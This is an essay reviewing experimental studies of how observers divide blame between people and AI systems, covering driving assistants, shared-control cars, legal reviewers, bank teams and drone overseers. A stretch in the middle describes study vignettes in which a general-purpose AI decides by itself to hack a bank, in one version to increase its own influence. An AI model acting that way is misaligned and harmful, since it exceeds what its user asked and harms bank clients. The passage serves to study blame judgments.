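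They built a simulated commute on an eight-by-eight grid. A human and an AI share a car and must reach the human's workplace before time runs out. Only the human knows which roads are closed, and only the AI knows where traffic is heavy. Neither knows about accidents until the car gets close. One of them drives first, and at some point the AI asks the human to decide who should drive the rest of the way.

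Tsirtsis and colleagues predict the human's responsibility for arriving late from two quantities. One is how strongly we would have expected her to make the other choice, given what she believed at the time. The other is how likely that choice was to get them there. With E for the first and S for the second, the model is

human's responsibility = a + bE + cS + d(E × S)

where a, b, c and d are weights that they estimated from participants' answers. A human who hands control to the AI although she knows that a closed road lies ahead scores high on E. If she would have arrived on time by driving herself, she scores high on S as well. The AI's predicted responsibility depends on whether they would have arrived on time without its help, and it rises as the human's falls.

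Fifty people recruited online watched 16 commutes, all of which failed, and rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100. The commutes came in pairs with the same route and decisions, although Tsirtsis and colleagues mirrored one map in each pair so that participants wouldn't recognise it. Apart from this, the two commutes in a pair differed only in the traffic at one spot, which determined whether the human's other choice would have succeeded. Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible when it would have. The uncertainty interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so this may have made no difference to the ratings.

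The full model still predicted the average ratings of the human well, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 16 commutes, against 0.38 for a simple model that counted only how long she drove. The simple model was much better at predicting ratings of the AI, with a correlation of 0.96 against the full model's 0.64. People apparently judged the human by what she should have decided and the AI by how much it drove. Their average rating of the AI stayed the same whether the human's decision was right or wrong.

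The model also did not capture how much individuals differed. It had the best overall predictive score, but it best described only 3 of the 50 participants, while driving time alone best described 21. An average over people who use different rules can look like a rule that hardly any of them use. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that people may have different ideas of responsibility, or that some may not have bothered to think through every commute.

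### One crash, three calculations

The example of the driver at the foggy junction shows the differences more clearly. Suppose her assistant warns her half the time over many such junctions, and she goes against it 10 per cent of the time. Today she drives on and hits the other car. In one version the assistant stayed silent, and in the other it warned her by vibrating the wheel.

| Method | Assistant stayed silent | Wheel vibrated |
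|---|---|---|
| ResQu share over all her trips | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reasonableness of driving on | 1 | 0.02 |
| Rule based on what she would have done alone | AI and its designer | Driver, if she would have crashed without the assistant too |
| Predicted blame from observers | Lower | Higher |

The ResQu share is the same in both columns because it describes her habits, not this crash. The reasonableness scores assume a loss of 1 unit for braking and 10 for a crash, with a 2 per cent chance of another car after silence and 50 per cent after a vibration. In the first version, driving on has an average loss of 0.2, which is better than braking. In the second, the average loss is 5, which is 4 worse than braking, so the score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. Measuring the same losses in units ten times as large would raise that score to 0.67, so the figure means little until someone justifies the scale.

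Qi and colleagues' rule applies only if we treat the vibration as a request for human help and silence as a failure to ask. If the assistant stays silent and the driver crashes, the assistant and its designer are then responsible, even if she would have crashed without the assistant. If it vibrates and she would have crashed anyway, the driver is responsible. But if the vibration startles her into the junction when she would otherwise have stopped, the assistant and its designer are responsible.

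Tsirtsis and colleagues' model predicts that observers will blame the driver more after a vibration, because they would have expected her to brake. The model is less useful for judging the assistant. Its term for what would have happened without the AI counts only if the AI drove for part of the trip, and this assistant never drives. The simple model that worked well for the AI would also give this assistant the lowest possible score. Yet participants in Longin and colleagues' study held an assistant partly responsible even though it could only warn the driver.

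## How observers judge drivers and the AI that assists them

The driver in those calculations crashed after getting no warning or after ignoring one. Longin and colleagues asked people to judge a more careful driver, Alex. *The Social Role of AI Advisers* (Longin, 2023), the dissertation that includes the study, prints the stories in full. Alex approaches a stop sign in fog in a car whose "expert-level" AI assistant scans the surroundings with radar. The assistant warns Alex by voice or vibration, and Alex brakes as advised. Alex still collides with another car in one version but not in the other.

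In the comparison stories, a wiring fault has disabled the assistant. Alex knows this, drives anyway and brakes on instinct, and the story again ends with or without a crash. Alex brakes in every version, and the assistant never gives a wrong warning.

In this vignette study, 746 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one short invented story. They then used a slider from −100 ("completely disagree") to 100 ("completely agree") to rate statements such as "Alex is responsible for the accident". If there was no crash, the statement was about responsibility for avoiding one. Participants rated the assistant in the same way. Their ratings of blame or praise, and of who had caused the outcome, followed the same pattern as their responsibility ratings.

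| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the driver's rating when the assistant was on | −28 | −43 |
| Change in the assistant's rating when it was on | +47 | +137 |
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, assistant off | 143 | 165 |
| Driver's rating minus the assistant's, assistant on | 68 | −14 |

Observers rated the driver lower and the assistant higher when the assistant was on, whatever the outcome. The assistant's rating was 86 points higher when Alex avoided the crash than when Alex crashed. When the assistant was on, the driver's rating differed by only about 3 points between the two outcomes.

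### What the ratings amount to

The slider records how strongly people agree with a statement, not how much responsibility they assign. A 47-point rise could mean that someone went from strong to mild disagreement.

That seems to be what happened after a crash. With the assistant off, the driver's average rating was 18 points lower after a crash than after a safe outcome, so it was at most 82. The inactive assistant's rating was 143 points below the driver's, so at most −61. The active assistant's was 47 points higher than that, so at most about −14. Since no rating can fall below −100, the same arithmetic puts it at about −49 or higher. On average, participants therefore disagreed that the active assistant was responsible for the crash, though less firmly than when it was off. After a safe outcome, its average rating must have been between about 37 and 72, so participants clearly agreed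 that it was responsible.

The ratings varied a lot between people, so a fair number may still have held the assistant responsible for the crash. But "partly responsible" describes the average answer well only when things went right. Longin and colleagues describe the active assistant as praised but not blamed, which fits these figures better than their paper's title does.

### The comparison with fog lights

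Their larger claim is that people divide responsibility this way only when the device is intelligent. They tested it with another 194 participants, who read about a device without AI. In the abstract, they call this a comparison of AI-powered and non-AI-powered warning systems, but the device in the story was a set of very bright fog lights. In one version, the lights show Alex the outline of an approaching car and Alex brakes, but the cars still collide. In the other, a wiring fault keeps the lights from working.

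The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the lights were on, with an interval from about −29 to −6. The lights' own rating was 14 points lower, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Longin and colleagues nevertheless report that it made no difference whether the lights were on. They base this on a separate statistical model, whose interval for the driver, converted to the same scale, runs from about −40 to 6. The results probably differ because this model treats slider ratings as proportions of yes-or-no answers, which can make them look noisier than they are. Even if the wider interval is the right one, it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one found with the AI.

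The main study has the same mismatch. When there was no crash, the active assistant's rating was 14 points higher than the driver's, with an interval from 4 to 24. Longin and colleagues still call the two equally responsible because their model found no significant difference.

They also fitted separate models to the AI study and the fog-light study, and compared the patterns without directly testing the difference. An effect that is significant in one study and not in another may still be the same size in both. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 with the lights, a difference of 11 points. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about −4 to 26 points for that difference, so the results don't show that AI lowers the driver's rating more than fog lights do.

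For the devices themselves, however, the assistant's rating rose by 47 points and the lights' fell by 14. This 61-point difference has an interval of roughly 44 to 78, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The assistant's intelligence may not explain why people judged it differently from the fog lights. Fog lights let the driver see a danger, whereas the assistant detects the danger and tells the driver about it. The stories also describe one device as an expert-level assistant and the other as a set of lights. A simple radar alarm that beeps when something comes close would have been a better comparison, because it warns the driver without any AI. If people rated the alarm like the assistant, then the warning would explain why they hold the assistant responsible.

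The driver's lower rating with both devices could have another explanation. When the device was off, Alex set out knowing that it was broken and then drove in fog. Some participants may have blamed Alex for taking that risk. If so, the driver with a working device got a lower rating because they hadn't taken that risk, rather than because the device shared the responsibility.

The study also had no version in which the fog lights helped Alex avoid a crash, so its largest effect, the 137-point rise, has no comparison without AI. Longin acknowledges this gap in the dissertation and expects that the difference between AI and other tools would also hold when a crash was avoided. It might not, because people could easily agree that good lights were responsible for avoiding an accident.

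So the study gives good evidence that people credit a working AI assistant when a driver avoids a crash. It gives weaker evidence that they treat an AI differently from other devices after a crash, and hardly any that they judge the driver less harshly *because* the device is an AI.

### When the driver or the machine makes a mistake

Alex's assistant gives a correct warning, so the study can't show how people judge an assistant that fails. Experiments on cars that a human and a machine control together come closer to testing this. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reported three such experiments, and the journal version (Awad and Levine, 2020) reported five.

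Each shared car in the stories has a main driver, who steers, and a second driver, who watches and can take over. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In every story, the car kills a pedestrian. In one kind of story, the main driver is on a safe course when the second driver swerves into the pedestrian, so only the second driver makes a mistake. In the other, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver doesn't step in, so both drivers make a mistake.

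In the first experiment, 786 people in the United States rated from 0 to 100 how far each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The two questions produced no significant difference, so Awad and colleagues combined them:

| Main driver | Second driver | Only the second driver errs: main / second | Both err: main / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
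| Human | Machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on that driver, and it made little difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both made a mistake, participants blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a human (53 or 57 points) than if it shared the car with another machine (68 or 69). They blamed the human in a mixed pair (73 or 78 points) about as much as a driver in a car with two humans.

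A second experiment compared cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine with a fully automated car. The machine got 76 points when it drove alone and failed to swerve, 60 when it was the main driver with a human monitoring it, and 49 when it was monitoring a human driver.

The human got more blame than the machine in every experiment, but it is hard to tell how large this effect is in general. Awad and Levine estimate a gap of about 17 points in the first two experiments, when both the human and the machine erred. In the third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the gap was under 4 points, perhaps because neither choice is clearly a mistake. Of the last two experiments, one with 375 participants found a gap of about 11 points, and the other, the largest of all with 2,000 participants, found the smallest gap, under 3 points.

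Participants in a study by Awad and colleagues rated humans and machines as equally competent drivers, whether they gave these ratings before or after reading about the crash. So people don't seem to excuse machines because they think machines drive badly. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that people may be unsure what kind of agent a machine is and what it means to blame one.

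On its own, that uncertainty should reduce blame for machines in every case, yet a machine that errs alone gets more than 80 points. Perhaps people are willing to blame a machine when only the machine made a mistake, but shift blame to the human when the human also made one. The table is consistent with this explanation but can't show that it is the reason.

It is also unclear whom people have in mind when they blame the machine. In the second experiment, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it, and Awad and colleagues combined the answers. They suggest that people who blame a car may really want the company punished, or may blame the car without any moral judgement, as they might blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes.

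A low score, such as 20 or 30, may mean little more than that someone was involved. The person sitting in the fully automated car got about 30 points although she wasn't driving, and the makers of an ordinary car got 18 or 36, depending on the story, for a crash that its human driver caused.

Awad and colleagues compare their results with the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which neither the Autopilot system nor the driver braked. Reports soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but later investigation found no evidence for them. Awad and colleagues see the spread of these reports as a sign that their findings apply outside the laboratory, but a rumour about one crash is weak evidence for that.

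The researchers also worry that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, one of them, Iyad Rahwan, says the public and perhaps the courts "would tend to absolve technology". The ratings don't support a claim that strong, since a score of 53 out of 100 hardly absolves the technology. A jury also hears far more evidence than a paragraph about a crash contains.

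Of these cars, the one with a human driving and a machine monitoring is most like a car with an assistant. These results suggest that if the woman at the foggy junction wrongly drives on and her warning system fails to warn her, observers would blame her more than the system. Her system's blame rating might be below 53, because it can only warn her, while the machine in the stories could have taken control. The fog would also give her an excuse that the drivers in the stories don't have.

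Neither research team tested a driver who ignores a correct warning, the case in which it matters most that an assistant can only advise. Alex always follows the assistant's advice, and in the shared cars the driver and the watching machine both fail. Tsirtsis and colleagues' model predicts that observers would put more blame on a driver who ignored a correct warning.

### Why credit comes more easily than blame

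Longin and colleagues were surprised that participants credited the assistant more than they blamed it, because people judging other people tend to do the opposite. Bahador Bahrami, one of the researchers, suggests in LMU Munich's *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes* (2023) that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit something that isn't human. After a harm, they look for someone who could have meant it or known better, and a machine doesn't fit that description well. Longin and colleagues' paper cites a similar finding by Stuart and Kneer, that people blamed an AI less when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral.

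The effect may not be specific to machines. The paper also cites a study by Palmeira and colleagues of advice between humans, in which people saw an adviser as more in control, and so more responsible, when things went well. If the same thing happened here, observers would have judged a human passenger who called out a warning the same way they judged the AI, but the driving study didn't include such a passenger.

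A simpler explanation is that the assistant's warning has a different effect in each story. In both, the assistant gives the same correct warning and Alex acts on it. When Alex stops in time, the warning probably helped, so it makes sense to hold the assistant partly responsible for avoiding the crash. When Alex crashes anyway, the warning failed to prevent the crash but didn't cause it. Anyone who thought only about causes would give the assistant credit in the first story and little or no blame in the second, without any special attitude to machines.

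Awad and colleagues' results support this reading to some extent. The machines in their scenarios do make mistakes, and one that swerved into a pedestrian while a human was driving safely got about 84 points out of 100. People are evidently willing to blame a machine that has done something wrong. To find out whether they credit assistants more readily than they blame them, a study would need an assistant that is wrong as often as it is right, for example one that stays silent before one crash and gives a false alarm before another.

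If people credit assistants more readily than they blame them, users lose some of the credit for good outcomes but keep most of the responsibility for bad ones. In Longin and colleagues' study, observers rated the driver with a working assistant 14 points below the assistant for avoiding the crash and 68 points above it for crashing.

### A tool that people also hold responsible

Participants also strongly agreed that the assistant "is a tool", whether it was on or off and whether or not there was a crash. Longin and colleagues see a conflict between this belief and the responsibility ratings, since people don't normally hold tools responsible. They compare this conflict to how four-year-olds rarely say that a robot is alive but still say that it can think and feel. They think people react to an AI as something like an agent even though they say it isn't one.

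Longin said in an interview for *Held responsible, yet mere tools* (Dolan, 2023) that participants had insisted the assistants were "just tools". But the statement they rated doesn't include the word "just". A person can call something a tool and still think of it as an agent, as Köhler does with working dogs.

The word "responsible" is just as flexible, because it can mean only that something caused an outcome, as when a faulty valve is responsible for a flood. Someone who gives the assistant a high rating for avoiding a crash may mean that its warning prevented the crash. A tool can be responsible in that sense, so the two answers agree. The separate ratings for praise and blame count somewhat against this reading, since they followed the same pattern as the ratings for cause. But participants could have failed to distinguish much between the questions, as seems to have happened in Awad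 and colleagues' experiments.

Participants' answers about crashes conflict less, because the average participant called the assistant a tool and disagreed that it was responsible. The puzzle is mainly about credit, and a follow-up question could help settle it. People who credit the assistant see it as more than a cause if they also think it deserves thanks or should have to explain itself when it fails, but probably not if they only think the manufacturer should keep selling it.

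### Assistants that say more than "obstacle ahead"

Both lines of research predate today's assistants. Awad and colleagues collected the data for their first two experiments in 2017, and Longin and colleagues published their study in July 2023. The assistant in Longin and colleagues' study can't explain what it has detected or answer questions.

This limits what we can learn from one of the study's clearer results, that ratings were much the same whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. The estimated difference was close to zero, with an interval of about 20 points either way. Longin and colleagues had thought that a voice might make the assistant seem more like another person. But participants only read about the voice, and it gave the driver no more information than the vibration did. Ophelia Deroy, another of the researchers, makes this point in LMU Munich's account and adds that ChatGPT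 gives much more information and that richer interaction makes it easier to see a system as human.

Alex could get a warning from a language model that a car is approaching from the right at 50 kilometres an hour and that braking now would leave two metres to spare. If Alex relied on that estimate and it was wrong, observers might blame the assistant more than they blamed a vibrating wheel, because it gave a false reason. They might also blame Alex less for believing it. But a detailed explanation gives the driver more to check, at least when there is time, so some observers might expect more of Alex too. Ratings of a two-word warning can't show which reaction would be stronger.

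## How judgments shift with the AI's latitude and with the kind of partner

Alex's assistant could only warn, so Alex chose every action. Many current systems, such as coding agents, have more latitude. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI chose and asked people who was to blame for the result.

Their participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, read about Henry Brown, who uses a general-purpose AI. The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

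In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided to hack the bank. They gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. When they explained their ratings, they mentioned intent or foreseeability most often (26 per cent of responses), followed by autonomy (20 per cent) and the breaking of norms (18 per cent).

The second study had about 160 participants and three versions of the story. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In the second, he makes the same vague request as before and the AI decides how to carry it out. In the third, he only mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign. The AI then works out that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank for that reason.

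| Version | Brown: cause | Brown: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82.0 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 47.4 |
| AI chooses the means | 50.9 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses the goal too | 48.0 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 73.2 |

When the AI chose the means, Brown got 37 fewer points of blame and the AI got 26 more. Letting the AI choose the goal as well changed both ratings by less than a point, but with just over 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. Brown still got 49 points in the last version, although he asked for nothing.

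Brown's criminal intent could also explain the large difference between the first two versions. He orders a crime only in the first, where the story also calls him "a malicious user". In the second, he makes an innocent if careless request. People would blame a man who orders a bank robbery more than one who asks for money, however much he leaves his accomplice to decide. To separate intent from latitude, a study could have Brown tell the AI to steal from the bank and let it work out how. If people blamed him about as much as when he specified the hack, his intent would explain most of the difference.

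Participants' ratings of the AI are better evidence that latitude matters, because the AI hacks the bank in every version. They blamed it much less when Brown had ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado compare this with a study by Cheung and colleagues in which one human told another what to do, and people generally saw the one who acted as the main cause. A human can refuse an order, and participants may have thought the AI could not.

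But participants also thought the AI was less able to foresee the losses when it was following orders (52 points) than when the hack was its own idea (69). That is odd, because an AI told to break into bank accounts has just as much reason to expect losses. Perhaps participants first decided who was to blame and then adjusted their other answers to fit.

### The same role for a human and an AI

In a third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. The AI now tells Brown to hack the bank, or simply to generate money, and Brown does the hacking. Another 160 people took part. Combined with the second study, their answers show how much blame a human and an AI get for playing the same part:

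| Role | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out the order | 87 | 47 |
| Makes the vague request | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack after the vague request | 94 | 74 |

The human got at least 20 points more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was widest for carrying out an order, which fits the idea that people expect a human to refuse. Role also mattered a lot. After a vague request, whoever decided to hack the bank got most of the blame, whether human or AI.

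The figures in each row come from separately recruited groups, with average ages of about 38 and 45. The swapped story is also rather strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and some participants may not have taken that literally. Every pair in these studies was one human and one AI, so the results can't show whether Brown would have got less blame with a human accomplice.

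### Adding the developer, or splitting the AI in two

Carro and Lagnado's last two studies, each with about 160 participants, added more parties to the story. One added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while it worked.

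The other study left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which plans the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carries them out.

| Story | Brown's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer added, Brown orders the hack | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Developer added, AI chooses the means | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI split, Brown orders the hack | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | – |
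| AI split, AI chooses the means | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | – |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions, although the developer neither wanted the hack nor took part in it. When Brown ordered the hack, the extra parties made little difference to his blame. When he made only the vague request, his blame was 50 in the second study, compared with 36 when the story included the developer and 28 when the AI was in two parts.

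That comparison somewhat exaggerates the developer's effect, because the second study's story mentions Brown's campaign plans and the later stories do not. The first study's story also left them out, and Brown received 45 points of blame there. Compared with that, adding the developer lowered his blame by about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and splitting the AI lowered it by about 17, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Brown's shopping trip may have hidden part of the developer's effect, because it gave people a new reason to blame him.

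Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parties they see, even though each party was rated on its own scale and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. If so, the wording of an incident report could affect how people judge the user, because the same event can be described with one AI party ("an AI hacked the bank") or two ("a language model planned the hack and a tool carried it out").

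They also report that splitting the AI into two parts lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating of the language model alone, and the two parts together average 74, so the drop is probably smaller than they say.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But Matthias argued that nobody may *deserve* blame for what a learning machine does, and people's willingness to blame someone can't refute that. The developer in these stories had also done something wrong, either by ignoring test results or by not testing enough. A better test would be a story in which the developer and the user both took every reasonable precaution, but none of the five studies includes one.

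### A reviewer who could still say no

Carro and Lagnado's main comparison mixes latitude with criminal intent. Liu and Li (2026) avoided that problem in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, because nobody in their stories means any harm. They asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 to judge a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. Each participant read one of three versions and rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI were, from 1 to 7.

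| What the AI does | What the reviewer does | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | Assesses the evidence and makes the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends a decision and gives reasons | Can inspect the evidence, and revise or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis | Checks for obvious procedural errors, then confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

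About two-thirds of the drop in the reviewer's responsibility came between the first version and the middle one. In the middle version, the reviewer could still reject what the AI proposed, so the AI counts as an assistant there too. Participants still thought the reviewer was more responsible than the AI, but by a much smaller margin.

Liu and Li point out that they varied at the same time what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could step in. At least two of the five questions about control, who chooses the means and who can realistically stop a mistake, have different answers from one version to the next. The study therefore can't show that keeping the final say protects people from less blame than one might expect, or that it leaves them less accountable than designers hope.

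The source of the mistake also changed. In the first version, the reviewer misjudges the evidence, while in the middle one, the AI misjudges it and the reviewer fails to notice. People may think that missing someone else's error is less serious than making one. If so, they might have given the reviewer the same lower rating if a junior clerk had written the draft.

A study with four versions could separate some of these explanations. The AI would either organise documents or recommend a decision, and the reviewer would either have full power to change the outcome or be limited to a procedural check. If the reviewer's rating fell whenever the AI recommended a decision, whatever the reviewer's powers, authority would not be the main reason.

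Liu and Li also asked participants how far the decision was the reviewer's own and how much control the reviewer had. Both ratings fell from version to version, and participants who gave higher ratings also held the reviewer more responsible. But the questions partly repeat what participants had just read. Someone told that the reviewer only checks for procedural errors will naturally answer that the reviewer had little control. Liu and Li therefore don't claim to have found the psychological cause.

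The study's results are missing 18 of the 318 people who entered the recruitment process, and Liu and Li can't establish why or whether those people had already read a story. This is a weakness, but it can't explain the main result. Even if all 18 had read the middle version and given the reviewer the highest possible rating, that version's average would have risen only to about 4.8, still well below 5.56.

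### An AI in place of a colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how replacing a human partner with an AI affects a person's responsibility. The studies had 1,801 English-speaking participants in total. In each story, a bank employee processes loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague, and an internal investigation finds that the team made a mistake. The story doesn't indicate which of the two made it.

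Some participants imagined that they were the employee, while others judged someone else. They used sliders from 0 to 100, on which a higher number means more responsibility for the employee:

| Study | Employee | Mistake | With a colleague | With an AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 41 | 48 | 7 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified client finances | 51 | 65 | 13–14 |
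| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 54 | 65 | 11 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans that clients couldn't afford | 48 | 59 | 10 |
| 4 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| 4 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 45 | 56 | 10 |

(The paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances, hence the range.)

People rated the employee more responsible with an AI partner every time, by 7 to 14 points. They did this even when they were judging themselves and could have blamed the AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

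Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as having less autonomy than a human colleague. In the second study, participants also divided autonomy between the employee and the partner, giving the employee about 70 points with an AI and about 53 with a colleague. In a statistical model, this difference in autonomy accounted for roughly 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the employee's responsibility.

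They tested two other explanations. One was that working with an AI threatens people's sense of worth, so they accept responsibility to show that they still matter. But participants who imagined an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened. The other was that people think an AI lacks a mind. Participants did rate the AI lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong and understanding how others feel, but these ratings didn't predict how much responsibility they gave the employee.

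The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so someone who had just blamed the employee may have described the employee as more autonomous to be consistent. The autonomy questions also used the same kind of slider as the responsibility questions, whereas the questions about mind used a 7-point scale. This difference may have made autonomy look like a better explanation than mind. A stronger test would be to tell some participants that the AI could set its own procedure and others that it had to follow the employee's instructions.

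Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't preregister any of the studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Without preregistration, researchers can more easily choose the analysis that gives the best result, even unintentionally. This matters most for the first study, where the 7-point difference was only just statistically significant, and for the explanation in terms of autonomy. The main effect is more secure because it appeared again, much more clearly, in three further studies. The data and code are public, so others can check the analysis.

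People also disagreed a lot around the average of 65. In the second and third studies, ratings varied far more when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. Most people split responsibility almost evenly between two humans. When the partner was an AI, some evidently held the employee almost wholly responsible, and others probably put most of the responsibility on the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues think an even split would be the rational answer for both kinds of team, since participants had no evidence about who made the mistake. That is right if the question is who probably *caused* the error. But if an AI can't be morally responsible for anything, as most philosophers believe, it can't bear half of the moral responsibility. The sliders also let participants assign responsibility only to the two partners, and not to the bank that had paired an employee with the system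 or the company that had built it. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies blamed a careless developer more than the AI, so a third option might have changed the result considerably.

### When it is clear who did wrong

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame? Blame Attribution in Autonomous Human-Machine Interactions*, found no such preference for blaming the human. Across three studies, 628 participants read about humans and machines that each acted autonomously in driving, medicine or war. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had followed one, by about the same margin for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

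The two sets of results are compatible. People who know that a machine ran a red light can judge it by what it did. In the bank stories, they know only that someone in the team made a mistake, so they must rely on general beliefs about employees and AI systems. The machines in Meier and colleagues' stories also acted autonomously, so participants had less reason to see them as merely carrying out a human's wishes. If people hold humans more responsible because they think AI systems lack autonomy, they should do so less when a story says that the AI is autonomous.

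Carro and Lagnado's results fit this less well. The AI in their story decided entirely on its own to rob a bank, yet participants gave it 74 points of blame, compared with 94 for a human who did the same. One possible reason is that the story describes the AI as something millions of people use, much as they use writing assistants. That may have made it seem like a malfunctioning product even though it chose its own means.

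The kind of partner also seems to matter little when the partner only gives advice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examined how people judge a decision-maker who follows or defies advice. When the decision-maker followed it, participants shifted slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI, a difference of 2 or 3 points on scores that averaged between 35 and 38. They didn't punish the decision-maker any less when the advice came from a human rather than an AI. When the decision-maker defied unselfish advice, its source made no significant difference to responsibility.

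This effect is in the same direction as in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies but much smaller. The likely reason is again that everyone can see who made the choice. An adviser, whether human or AI, influences the decision without making it.

### Alone, with an AI or with a colleague

Studies of observers seem to disagree about whether an AI protects people from blame because they compare the person with different things. Longin and colleagues found that people held a driver less responsible when her assistant was working than when she drove without help. Liu and Li found that people held a reviewer less responsible as the AI did more, compared with when the reviewer did nearly all the work alone. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held a bank employee more responsible when the employee worked with an AI than with a human colleague.

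All of this could be true of the same person. Suppose observers would give a loan officer 90 points of responsibility for a mistake she made alone, 65 if she made it in a team with an AI, and 51 if she made it in a team with a colleague. The last two figures come from Nyilasy and colleagues' second study, and the 90 is invented. Working with the AI would then reduce her responsibility by 25 points compared with working alone, but leave her with 14 points more than working with a colleague would.

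This is an inference across studies, since none of them compared all three situations. The studies also differ in many other ways. For example, the driver's assistant gave a correct warning, while the bank employee's partner may or may not have made the mistake.

"More responsible" is also ambiguous here. In three of Nyilasy and colleagues' four studies, moving the slider towards the employee moved it away from the partner. So the result might mean that people blame the employee more, or only that they blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague.

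Awad and colleagues' study of shared-control cars suggests that the second reading is right. Participants rated each driver separately, and when both erred, a human got about as much blame alongside a machine as alongside another human, while the machine got less. If we convert these ratings into shares of the total blame, the human's share rises from 50 per cent with another human to 56 or 60 per cent with a machine, mainly because the machine is blamed less. That increase is close to the one in the bank studies.

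If an employee's own blame stays the same when she works with an AI, her only disadvantage is that she has nobody to share the blame with. If her own blame really rises, working with an AI exposes her to criticism that she would have escaped in a human team. A study could settle this by describing the same mistake by an employee who works alone, with an AI or with a colleague, and asking participants to rate the blame of every party separately, including the bank and the AI's developer.

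Whether people get more or less blame than if they had worked alone also depends on what they do with the AI's help. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite US experimental evidence that lay jurors are more likely to hold a doctor liable if the doctor rejected an AI's recommendation. A doctor who follows the AI may therefore share some of the responsibility with it, while one who overrules it and is wrong may get more blame than if she had never consulted it.

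## When the person's control is limited or only nominal

A person has only nominal control over an AI if she has authority on paper but lacks the time, knowledge or options to use it. A doctor who can overrule her software has more control than that, even if she may be blamed later for overruling it. A nominal controller's approval still makes the AI an assistant in the formal sense, and it gives others someone to blame when something goes wrong, whether or not she deserves it.

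### An overseer with one option

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied what happens when an overseer's options disappear. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone, and 274 remained after data checks. Each participant watched ten short flight videos. Thirty seconds into each, a sound announced a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

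An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always still available, so participants with a single option only had to click on it.

In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked sensible. Faas and colleagues did this so they could ask everyone about "the crash of the drone", since someone who had accepted the AI's only option nine times might never have seen a crash.

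Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with one option also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it, which fits the control and knowledge conditions for moral responsibility.

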